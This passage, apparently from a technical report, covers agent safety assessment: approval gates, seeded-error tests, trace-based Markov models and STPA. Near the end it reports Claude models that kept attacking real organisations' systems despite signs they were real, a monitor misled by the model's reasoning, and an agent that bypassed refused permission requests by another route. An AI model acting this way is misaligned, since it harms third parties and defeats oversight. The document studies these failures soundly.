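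Asking approvers how sure they are will not replace that measurement. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but these checks would not have exposed the silent defects. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Similarly, an approver could spend ten minutes comparing documents for an invoice from an invented supplier and still not make the phone call that would reveal the fraud.

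### Conditions on the miss probability

Because h depends on the circumstances in which a wrong proposal arrives, the assessor should calculate it as an average over those circumstances:

P(h) = Σ P(condition | wrong proposal) × P(h | condition).

H's average miss probability must weight each condition by its share of wrong proposals, not its share of all proposals. Suppose H misses 10 percent of errors on quiet days and 50 percent on busy ones. Busy days bring a fifth of all invoices but 60 percent of the wrong proposals, because many of those invoices come from new suppliers. Weighting by invoices gives a miss probability of 18 percent, while correctly weighting by wrong proposals gives 34 percent. Busy days are a common cause that makes P err more often and H miss a larger share of the errors.

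Too many requests can also lead people to switch the gate off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, users let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command and not its effect on the files. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. If users can switch the gate off, the tree needs another basic event beside h and g. The company can estimate the event's probability from the agents' settings, or eliminate the event by removing the option.

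Sending people fewer requests does not necessarily make them more careful. Yan gave a second group an automated reviewer that handled 8 of the 18 actions, leaving 10 prompts, 7 of them for unrequested actions. Participants approved 46 percent of those 7, not clearly different from the 40 percent in the first group. Participants in a third group wrote their own rules and received about 11 prompts each, but approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions that reached them. The first group spent only about 142 seconds on all its decisions, so the experiment was too short to show how a whole working day affects attention.

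An agent's accuracy does not determine the approver's workload. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work, while the other needed review of 29.6 percent. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest calling in a reviewer when several models disagree and treating that reviewer as a component with its own failure probability, though they did not evaluate the design. This design sends the approver fewer requests, but the approver never sees an error on which all the models agree.

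The evidence is weakest for rare errors. In Yan's experiment, 7 of 18 actions were wrong, while the payment approver might see one wrong proposal in several thousand. People probably look less carefully when they almost never find anything. If so, improving C would make h worse, because C would remove most of the errors that keep H alert.

The approver may also rely on an explanation written by the agent under review. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit this bias. An explanation can also mislead the approver without an attacker, because if P mistakes a wrong account number for the right one, its explanation will probably support the wrong number.

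To include this in the model, let u be the event that H relies on P's explanation and does not open the invoice. If the explanation always agrees with the proposal, the annotation for H becomes

H allows = h OR (u AND P wrong).

Every cut set that contains h already requires a wrong proposal, so the tree gains a copy of each with u in place of h, such as {m, u} and {p, c, u}. The approver provides no protection whenever u occurs. The developers could hide the explanation until H has compared the account numbers, but the comparison also fails if the number H checks against comes from M.

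A refusal must also end the attempt. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, but the agent continued by another route. If an approver has a 40 percent chance of approving each new version of a wrong request, independently of the earlier ones, the chance of approving at least one of three versions is 78 percent. The architecture model must therefore specify whether P may resubmit a refused payment.

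### Measuring the gate with seeded errors

A company can test its own gate by inserting wrong proposals among the real ones and counting how many H approves. Anthropic's experiment seeded one error per session and changed only the text of the prompt, so an approval never ran the dangerous command. The payment agent needs the same protection, because a seeded transfer that reached the bank would cause the top event. The safest design is to show H a false proposal while the hold contains no transfer.

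If H catches all of about 60 seeded errors, the 3/n rule supports a claim that H misses at most 5 percent. At 3,000 invoices a month and one seeded error per 500 requests, collecting 60 results takes ten months. If H misses 20 of the 60, the 95 percent interval runs from about 22 to 47 percent. That interval is wide, but it is far more informative than a nominal value from a reactor worksheet.

Seeding errors more often would shorten the wait, but it would also make errors less rare and might keep H more alert than real work does. Telling approvers about their misses has a similar effect. The added alertness may be a good reason to take these measures, since the test then also works as a safeguard, but the measured miss rate applies only while the seeding continues. With one or two approvers, the result describes those people more than the job, so a replacement needs new tests.

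Invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The company can reduce this problem by saving real mistakes that P made and C passed, then presenting them again with new dates and invoice numbers. They should appear at different times of day and on both busy and quiet days, so that the results cover the conditions in the formula for P(h).

Each kind of error also needs its own seeds. The company can imitate a wrong stored record by showing H a proposal whose account number differs from the invoice's. To imitate an invented supplier, it has to create one that looks real on paper and record whether H tries to verify it before approving the payment.

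## Building Markov models from architecture and from execution traces

A Markov model can represent the retries and long histories that a fault tree handles badly, but every transition between states needs a probability. An assessor can take those probabilities from annotations on the architecture or estimate them by counting transitions in recorded runs.

### Exporting a model from the architecture

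The standard way to build a Markov model from an architecture starts with the error states and events in an AADL error annex. *AADL Fault Modeling and Analysis Within an ARP4761 Safety Assessment* (Delange, Feiler and colleagues, 2014) describes an export from the AADL tool OSATE to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM calculates properties of a Markov model, such as the probability that the system ever reaches a certain state.

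The export turns each component into a PRISM module. The module has one variable for the component's current state and, for each output port, a variable for the error that the component is sending through it. An error event becomes a command of the form "in this state, move to that state with probability p". If a component reacts to a wrong input, its command reads the port variable of the neighbour that sent the input.

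The number p comes from the annotation's occurrence property. For a model with fixed time steps, engineers enter a probability per step. For a continuous-time model, they enter a rate, such as 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for an actuator that burns out.

One example in the report has three states: nominal, failed, and bad data, in which the system seems to work but outputs wrong values. Each day, a nominal system stays nominal with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.05. Repairs return a faulty system to nominal with probability 0.6 a day. If the system starts out nominal, the probabilities of nominal, bad data and failed are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 after one day, and 0.87, 0.055 and 0.075 after two.

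An assessor could describe the payment agent's planner P with the states "right proposal", "wrong but well-formed proposal" and "no proposal". The modules and commands would follow from the annotations as before, but the assessor would have no value to enter for p, so the resulting structure would have blank transitions. A program could still search it for a path from a wrong proposal to the bank without passing through the approval gate, or for a loop without an exit, but could not calculate how likely either is.

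The 2014 export also drops details that matter for an agent. It does not distinguish types of error as they spread, so an empty reply from the memory M would look the same as a wrong account number. It also ignores bindings, the AADL statements about which processor a component runs on. An assessor would naturally use a binding to record that P and the checker C run on the same LLM, and the exported model would omit this shared source of error.

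### The mathematics of an absorbing chain

Execution traces can provide the missing transition probabilities. If 100 of 2,000 recorded visits to the state "plan" led directly to failure, the estimated probability of moving from "plan" to failure is 0.05. Repeating this calculation for every pair of states gives an absorbing Markov chain, a model that moves randomly between states until it reaches one it cannot leave, here success or failure.

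Take an agent that plans, acts and then checks its result:

| From | Next step | Success | Back to plan | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Act: 0.95 | – | – | 0.05 |
| Act | Check: 0.90 | – | – | 0.10 |
| Check | – | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The matrix Q contains only the moves between states in which the run is still going. With the states in the order plan, act, check, its rows are (0, 0.95, 0), (0, 0, 0.90) and (0.30, 0, 0). The powers of Q give the probability of being in each state after one step, two steps and so on. Adding them all up gives the expected number of visits to each state before the run ends:

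N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Mathematicians call N the fundamental matrix. If R lists each state's probability of moving straight to success, then

P(success) = (first row of N) × R.

In the example, a run returns from "plan" to "plan" with probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.2565. The expected number of visits to "plan" is therefore 1/(1 − 0.2565), or 1.345. Multiplying by 0.95 gives 1.278 visits to "act", and multiplying that by 0.90 gives 1.150 visits to "check". Only "check" can lead directly to success, so the success probability is 1.150 × 0.65 = 0.747.

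The same row of N shows that about 6.7 percent of all runs fail while planning, 12.8 percent while acting and 5.7 percent at the check. For a safety assessment this split matters more than the total, because an agent that gives up while planning has probably done no harm. The assessor should give the top event its own absorbing state, separate from harmless failures.

The chain also gives the probability of success under a limit of d steps, which is the first row of (I − Q^d)N times R. This probability is 0.556 for three steps, 0.698 for six and 0.735 for nine, so a second attempt raises it much more than a third attempt does.

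### A retry that the chain forgets

All these results assume that the next move depends only on the current state. Suppose instead that planning fails 5 percent of the time at first but 15 percent of the time after a retry, perhaps because the failed attempt is still in the LLM's input. Let s be the probability of success from a repeated plan. Then

s = 0.85 × 0.90 × (0.65 + 0.30s), so s = 0.645.

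From the first plan, the probability of success is 0.95 × 0.90 × (0.65 + 0.30 × 0.645) = 0.721.

A chain with one planning state cannot represent this agent, because that state can have only one failure probability. If the assessor measured that probability on fresh tasks, the chain uses 5 percent and predicts 0.747, which is too high.

The problem is harder to notice when the chain is built by counting moves in complete traces. First and repeated plans together fail about 7.5 percent of the time, and a chain with that figure gives the correct overall success probability, 0.721. An assessor who compared only this overall result with the traces would therefore miss the error. The chain also predicts 0.721 for a run that the check has just sent back, when the true figure is 0.645. It would be wrong about design changes too. For example, if the check sent back half of all results and accepted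 45 percent, the chain would predict 0.642 instead of the correct 0.623.

The fix is to split the planning state into "first plan" and "repeated plan", with the check leading back to "repeated plan". The new chain gives 0.721 for a new run and 0.645 after a retry. If every further retry makes planning worse, each retry needs its own state. However, each yes-or-no fact recorded about the past can double the number of states, and the same traces must then provide estimates for all of them.

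### TraceToChain

Traces from a real agent do not come with labelled states. A program called TraceToChain, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) introduced in April 2026, finds the states and tests the resulting chain:

1. It describes each recorded step by features such as the type of tool, an error code and whether the step is a retry.
2. It groups similar steps into clusters, which become the states, and picks the number of clusters that separates the steps best.
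3. It counts the moves between states, adding one imaginary observation to every possible move so that none has probability zero.
4. An order test compares the chain with one in which the next move depends on the last two states. TraceToChain rejects the simpler chain if the longer memory improves the fit by more than its extra parameters cost.
5. A fit test compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number the chain predicts.
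6. It calculates an interval for each probability, once with a Bayesian method and once by resampling the traces.

The fit test and the order test detect different problems. On 15 artificial sets of traces in which each move depended on the last two states, the fit test rejected none of the chains and the order test rejected all.

Both the fit test and the order test can miss some kinds of memory. In the retry example, the chain with one planning state predicts that 75 percent of successful runs need no retry, and the true share is 77 percent. The fit test would need several thousand successful runs to detect this difference. The order test looks back only two states, but the errors that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced often took more steps than that to cause damage. The retry flag in the first step may help more than either test, because it can lead the program to put first and repeated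 plans into separate clusters.

In the main experiment, the researchers generated 400 traces for each of seven controlled frameworks, with states based on the MAST taxonomy of agent failures. They fitted a chain to half of each framework's traces and used it to predict how the success rate in the other half would rise with the number of steps. The largest error was 0.053, and all seven chains passed the tests.

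The artificial traces came from absorbing chains with some noise added, so the experiment shows only that TraceToChain can recover a chain where one exists. It leaves open whether agents behave like chains. The researchers have not yet validated the program on raw traces from SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software, or τ-bench, in which they use tools to serve customers. Both sets of traces first need consistent descriptions of their individual steps.

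An error of 0.05 is acceptable for comparing agents that succeed about 75 percent of the time, but not when the top event should happen once in 10,000 runs. The 95 percent intervals for single moves had a median width of about 0.11. The imaginary observations also matter for rare failures. In a chain with five states, a state with no failures in 100 visits still gets a failure probability of 1/107, or 0.9 percent.

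Those observations even give a small probability to moves that the software forbids, such as a step from the planner straight to the bank. Where the extracted workflow shows that the code blocks a move, the assessor should set its probability to zero and estimate the other probabilities from the traces.

### ProbGuard and TriCEGAR

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) combines traces with such prior knowledge. An expert picks the facts that define a state. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. The expert also rules out impossible moves between states, and ProbGuard adds an imaginary observation only to the remaining ones. While the agent is running, PRISM uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current state, and ProbGuard intervenes if this probability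 falls below a threshold.

Without the ProbGuard monitor, 40.6 percent of GPT-4o-mini runs in a household simulation were unsafe and 59.4 percent completed the task. When ProbGuard warned the agent and let it reconsider, 14.1 percent were unsafe and 47.7 percent completed the task. When it stopped the agent instead, 2.6 percent were unsafe and 10.4 percent completed the task. The Markov chain contains useful information about danger, but stopping the agent also prevented most task completions.

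The probabilities are less trustworthy. Wang and Wei also tried ProbGuard on a self-driving system that contains no LLM. With a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but at 0.5 it raised them in 75 percent of the safe cases and at 0.7 in all of them. They had only 30 traces for each household task, but they calculate that guaranteeing an estimate within 0.1 of the truth would take between 530 and about 100,000. Even that guarantee covers only errors from limited data, so it fails if the chosen facts leave out something that affects the agent's next move. Wang and Wei name this as the main threat to their results.

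*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the expert with a decision tree. The tree sorts recorded situations by simple questions, such as whether the agent has written any files yet, selected to best predict which tool the agent will use next. Each end point becomes a state. This saves work, but facts that predict the next tool do not always predict harm. In the payment agent, P's proposal goes to C whether the account number is right or wrong, so the tree would have no basis for separating the two cases.

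TriCEGAR produces a Markov decision process, a model that leaves the choice of tool open and gives probabilities only for what happens afterwards. The model checker Storm then finds the best cases over all ways to choose tools, which are the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure. If even the lowest failure probability is high, that is a good reason for an alarm, but a safety assessor would also need the highest failure probability.

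| | TraceToChain | ProbGuard | TriCEGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the states | Clusters of similar steps | Facts chosen by an expert | Facts that predict the next tool |
| Moves absent from the traces | Small probability | Small probability if the expert allows the move | Zero |
| Treatment of the agent's choices | Included in the probabilities | Included in the probabilities | Left open |

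Koohestani and colleagues planned but had not yet built a step that would split states whenever the model predicts behaviour the traces do not support. They tested the rest of the program on 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal traces of simple file operations. It detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual ratio of reading to writing, but it raised many false alarms for the second kind. They suspect that some states combined different behaviours. In *ATLAS* (2026), a newer project, an LLM guides how situations are grouped into states before a learning algorithm builds the model.

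### Precise scores from assumed rates

An assessor without traces can fill the blank transitions by judgement. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, do this in a framework called FRIESA-K, published in July 2026. Its risk score for one path to failure is

F × Rᵢ × E × S × A / K.

F is the frequency of the threat, Rᵢ its ability to reach the system, E the ease of exploiting it, S the severity of the outcome and A the amount by which the damage spreads. K measures how well the controls work:

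K = P(catastrophe without controls) / P(catastrophe with controls).

Both probabilities come from a Markov model with states such as compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. For an agent that handles bank loans, the model gives a 22.3 percent chance of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds and a K of 1.339, so the chance without controls would be about 30 percent. The agent's final score is 966,412, compared with 2,563,283 for a warehouse robot.

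These scores, which include a severity of 900,000 for the bank agent and 1.8 million for the robot, are calculated from default values, not measurements. Karim and colleagues say that the scores do not correspond to any unit of loss and that readers should use them only for comparison.

Even the comparison between the two agents mostly reflects the assumptions. The robot's score is 2.65 times the bank agent's, and the product of its assumed severity and amplification is 2.64 times as high. The remaining factors, including the Markov model's entire contribution, nearly cancel out. Karim and colleagues also ran 5,000 simulations with varying inputs, which put the 95th percentile for the bank agent at about 2.3 million. The spread of those results depends on how much they allowed each input to vary, so it is no substitute for an interval estimated from data.

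An assessor who has measured the transitions could still find the definition of K useful. It expresses a control's value as a ratio of two probabilities for the same path, which is easier to check than an expert's score out of ten.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

The simplest absorbing chain has one working state and the same chance of failure at every step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model of this kind for data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task can be before AI agents fail at it. METR expresses the length of a task as the time a human needs for it. In Ord's model an agent has a constant chance of failure in each of those minutes, so

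P(success) = 0.5^(t/T),

where t is the length of the task and T is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length squares the probability. An agent that completes a day's work half of the time would complete two days' work only a quarter of the time.

The model predicts that tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time are about a third as long as tasks it completes half of the time, and that tasks it completes 99 percent of the time are about one seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, METR estimated lengths of 15 minutes at 80 percent and 59 minutes at 50 percent, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that agents seldom recover from failing one.

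Some experiments found that earlier errors raise later error rates. If so, an assessor can't measure a constant rate on short tasks and extrapolate to longer ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long chains of very easy steps, in which they looked up numbers and kept a running total. Accuracy per step fell during a run, partly because the models made more mistakes after seeing their earlier ones in their input. Telling the models to check their own work did not fully fix this. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped considerably, but that works only if the older turns contain nothing it needs.

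According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which reviews the same experiments, larger models had the problem too, but it disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering. The retry example's jump from 5 to 15 percent is therefore realistic for a model that answers immediately, but may be too pessimistic for one that reasons first.

Analyses of METR's data seemed to show the opposite. Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that later researchers fitted curves in which the failure rate can rise or fall, and found that it falls as tasks get longer. Ord changed his mind in 2026, concluding that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

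Zhao shows that this conclusion does not follow from such curves. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1 percent chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 20 percent chance. The average chance of failure at the first step is 10.5 percent. After ten steps, most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and the average has dropped to 3 percent, even though the chance of failure per step stayed constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that the usual curves are compatible even with a failure rate that rises during each task.

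Agreement between repeated runs of the same task shows how much of the apparent decline comes from differences between tasks. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, two runs of one task will usually succeed together or fail together. In Zhao's model, the task length at which a single run succeeds half of the time is 4^(1/k) times the length at which four runs all succeed half of the time. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and rises during the task if k is larger. An earlier analysis of METR's runs by another team found factors of 2.33 and 2.39, which correspond to a k of about 1.6.

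That would show that the rate rises if the first steps of a long task were as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared first steps every time, and the largest part of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read. So the assumption was false, at least on these artificial tasks.

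As of November 2026, nobody has established whether an agent's failure rate rises, falls or stays constant during a realistic task, so an assessor should not use any of these models to extrapolate from short tasks to long ones. Testing on tasks as long as those the company actually uses makes extrapolation unnecessary. Recording at fixed checkpoints whether the run is still correct would help to show how the failure rate changes.

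### Memory as a hidden state

*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes long-running agents as non-Markovian because their decisions depend on stored context and retrieved evidence. The chain would be Markovian if its states included everything the agent has stored. In practice, the assessor's states omit most of this, so the contents of memory become a hidden state that affects every run.

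Suppose M has the wrong account number for 2 percent of suppliers, so that every payment to them goes wrong, and all other payments are correct. If each supplier receives equally many payments, a chain fitted to the traces has a failure probability of 2 percent per payment, which is correct on average. The chain therefore predicts that 82 percent of suppliers will receive ten correct payments in a row, when the true share is 98 percent. After a wrong payment, it still gives a 2 percent chance that the next payment to the same supplier will go wrong, although that payment is certain to fail.

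*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses this kind of discrepancy as a diagnostic. When several runs share a hidden condition, an unbroken series of successes is more likely than if the runs were independent. A company can compare the two figures, here 98 and 82 percent, and look for a hidden cause if they are far apart.

The states can then be split by the hidden condition, with one copy of the chain for a correct record and one for a wrong record. A wrong payment that the agent saves to M becomes an arrow from the first copy to the second, and a correction by the accounts department becomes an arrow back.

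A Markov model can include an agent's memory in its states as long as the relevant contents of that memory have only a few possible conditions. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that a finite-state model can describe the behaviour of an agent with bounded memory. If the agent can read and rewrite unlimited memory, no general method can answer some questions about its behaviour. In practice, bounding the memory may not be enough, because a single page of free text has too many possible contents to list. A memory that holds one account number per supplier, and that only a person may change, is much easier to model.

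### Symbols and intervals for unknown transitions

An assessor who lacks one probability can leave it in the chain as a symbol, much as Gleirscher and colleagues did for their driverless train. Let x be the probability that planning fails in the example with one planning state. The probability of success is then

P(success) = 0.585(1 − x) / (0.73 + 0.27x).

This is a parametric chain. The company can use it to set a limit on planning failures before anyone has tested the planner. If at least 70 percent of runs must succeed, planning can fail at most 9.6 percent of the time. With several unknown transitions, the formula soon becomes too long to read, but a program can still evaluate it.

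An interval chain instead gives the probability of each uncertain move a lower and an upper bound. If planning fails between 5 and 15 percent of the time, the success probability is between 0.645 and 0.747. With more than one uncertain move, the assessor cannot set every probability to its worst end, as they could in a fault tree, because the probabilities of the moves out of a state must add up to 1. Suppose the check leads to success with probability 0.60 to 0.70, back to planning with 0.25 to 0.35 and to failure with 0.02 to 0.08. The worst allowed combination is 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08, and the best is 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. Together with the interval for planning, these give a success probability between 0.608 and 0.787.

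The interval can mean that the failure probability of planning is one fixed but unknown number, or that it may take a different value within the interval at every visit. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (2026), a paper on control systems, uses the second meaning. It replaces a continuous system with a grid of cells, bounds the transition probabilities over each cell, and assumes the worst allowed values at each step. The resulting lower bound holds whichever allowed values occur at each step, so it also holds for the original system, even though the model omits the system's exact position within a cell.

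The same reasoning applies when the chain's states don't record whether a retry has occurred. An agent whose planning fails 5 percent of the time at first and 15 percent later stays within the interval at every step, and its true success probability, 0.721, lies between 0.645 and 0.747. An interval chain can therefore omit some of the split states, but the interval must include the failure probability after the worst possible history. A confidence interval around the pooled figure of 7.5 percent would not include it, and more traces would only make that interval narrower.

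Wide intervals raise the question of where to test next. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) has a good rule for a related problem. It builds a Markov chain from the possible outputs of a neural network and cuts off unlikely branches to keep the chain small, which leaves only an upper bound on the probability of a violation. To tighten the bound, it restores the branches with the highest value of

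P(reaching the state) × P(taking the missing branch).

An assessor can similarly rank uncertain transitions by how much each one's interval changes the final result. In the example, the interval for planning changes the success probability by 10 percentage points. An interval of 9 to 11 percent for failures while acting would change it by only 2, so the company should test planning next, especially planning after a retry.

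## Accidents in which no component fails

The trees and chains so far all start from ways a component's output can go wrong. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that many accidents don't start that way. One of Leveson's main examples, in *Engineering a Safer World*, is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was designed to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected contact with the ground. Unfolding the legs during the descent also produced brief false signals. Engineers knew this was normal, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

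The legs and the software both worked as specified. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident. A component fails when it does not perform the function its requirements define, so a component that meets a bad requirement has not failed. Making it more reliable would not help, because more reliable software would still have shut down the engines. Thomas, in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, lists flawed requirements, harmful interactions and software errors among the causes that fault tree analysis overlooks.

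Leveson and Thomas (2018) also argue in *STPA Handbook* that analysing components separately and combining the results works only if each component behaves the same alone as it does in the system, and if no feedback loops are involved. They add that calculating probabilities requires random failures, and that software and people do not fail at random. This last point is too strong for an LLM that receives a stable mix of requests, because it then has a well-defined probability of failure on demand. The assumption that components behave the same alone as together is a more serious problem for agents.

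### STPA and a payment sent twice

Leveson and Thomas recommend a different method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for commands that would be unsafe in particular circumstances, whether or not a component has failed.

Suppose the company now runs two copies of the payment agent, one that reads the mailbox and one that reads a portal where suppliers upload invoices. A supplier sends the same invoice both ways. Each agent proposes a transfer to the correct account, C finds no mismatch, two approvers each allow one transfer, and T carries out each request once. The supplier receives twice the amount owed. The annotation "T sends the same transfer twice after a retry" does not cover this case, because T received two valid requests.

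In the first step of STPA, the analyst lists the losses, which are outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. Here the losses are the company losing money and a supplier going unpaid. The analyst then states the hazards, which are conditions of the whole system that lead to a loss in the worst case. One hazard is that payments for an invoice exceed the amount owed. A hazard should not mention any component, because that would narrow the search too early. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that payments for an invoice must never exceed the amount owed.

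The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command what and what information comes back. Both agents propose transfers, the approvers allow or refuse them, and T instructs the bank. The bank's confirmation goes only to the agent that proposed the transfer. Leveson and Thomas warn that two controllers acting on the same process without communicating may make wrong assumptions about each other. Placing one above the other clarifies their responsibilities but can slow their reactions.

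In the third step, the analyst examines each command for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command "propose a transfer", the results might be:

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Neither agent proposes a transfer for an invoice that is due |
| Given when it does harm | The portal agent proposes a transfer for an invoice that the mailbox agent has already paid |
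| Given too early, too late or out of order | An agent proposes the full amount before the accounts department has entered a discount |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Not applicable to a single transfer, but a standing order could continue after the contract ends |

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but this applies only to the types of unsafe command. The analyst still has to identify the circumstances in which a command would be unsafe. The double payment stays in the table even though an approver sees every proposal, because STPA is a worst-case analysis and safeguards may not work.

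The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe command could occur. STPA separates a controller's process model, its picture of the current situation, from its control algorithm, which uses that picture to select a command. In an introduction to the method, Thomas (2024) explains that the Mars Polar Lander's computer disabled the thrusters because its process model wrongly showed the spacecraft on the ground. The portal agent's process model is similarly wrong because it still shows the invoice as unpaid. Perhaps the shared list of paid invoices updates only overnight, the two copies of the invoice carry different reference numbers, or the list is correct and the agent ignores it. The approvers don't catch the mistake because their screens show no earlier payments.

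These scenarios lead to requirements, which could include making each agent reserve an invoice in a shared ledger before proposing a transfer. The ledger must check that the invoice is unpaid and reserve it in a single step, since otherwise both agents could read "unpaid" at the same moment. The analyst then has to go through the table again, because an agent that crashes after reserving an invoice could leave the supplier unpaid. Watching for repeated actions would not be enough. In their experiments with agents that repeated finished work, Yu and colleagues flagged a run after three identical tool calls in a row, but here each agent makes only one call.

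### STPA applied to LLM agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA for a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send e-mails. In its example, a user books a private medical treatment at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting but reveals the treatment in its e-mail to colleagues. All three tools work correctly, and the harm comes from combining them.

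Their process starts with the people affected and what they value. It turns each value into a loss, asks which behaviour could cause that loss, and derives requirements. This leaves out the control structure and the four-way table. For the calendar agent, the process produces two rules:

- An e-mail must not contain information that is private from its recipient.
- Every change to an event must be followed directly by one e-mail to each attendee.

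A program outside the agent would intercept each tool call and then block it, allow it or ask the user. To do this, it needs labels for what each tool can do, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its output.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model written in the language Alloy, whose analyser searches every possible run up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found a leak of private data. Once the rules were added, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. They did not test a running agent or establish how many risky interactions the process finds, how often it would interrupt users or how well it works with real tools. Their results support this way of enforcing rules against known hazards, provided the labels are right, but do not show that STPA finds the hazards.

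*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses an LLM to write hazard analyses. The controllers include the LLM, a set of validators, a voting program and the engineer on call. The analysis produced 29 principles, each tied to the place in the code that enforces it. To support the principles, the paper reports what happened when several leading models ran the tool on its own design. This is a useful consistency check, but hazards that the tool generally misses could be missing from both analyses.

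Analysts can also draw on published lists of interaction problems in the third and fourth steps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six failure modes for agents within one organisation. In one of them, an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or will do, which fits the double payment well.

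### Incidents in a misconfigured test environment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts gave the models a fictional target and stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

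The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, and it failed. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if it had worked. Whether the models also failed depends on what was required of them. Judged only by the prompt, a model that kept working on its task with the systems it could reach did what it was asked. But Anthropic also expects Claude to behave appropriately when other layers of protection fail, and by that standard the models failed too.

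In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as simulated. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic concluded instead that the models' behaviour was misaligned.

Some of these experiments altered the evidence and reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the recorded incident. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Copies of the model that saw single results without the earlier context were much more likely to treat them as signs of a real system.

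STPA covers both parts of this explanation. Leveson and Thomas list correct feedback that a controller misreads or ignores as one cause of a wrong process model, which matches what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. But if clearer evidence hardly changes Mythos 5's actions, a wrong process model cannot be the whole explanation, and the way it chose its actions was also at fault. Anthropic calls this second fault recklessness. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead significantly less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, so better information would probably have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

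With hindsight, an analyst can easily draw a fault tree with an AND gate over "the isolation fails" and "the model continues despite signs that the systems are real". Anthropic has rough figures for the probability of the second event given the first. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because some models correctly said that the replication was a simulation.

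Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. STPA would have prompted an analyst to ask about ignored feedback. But Anthropic's account does not mention an earlier STPA, so the incidents cannot show whether one would have exposed the problem.

Anthropic also found a harmful interaction between a model and a monitor. A monitor that reads records of completed runs flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. An approver who relies on the payment agent's own explanation of a transfer has the same weakness.

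### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

In the Anthropic incidents, each model worked alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams could behave less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

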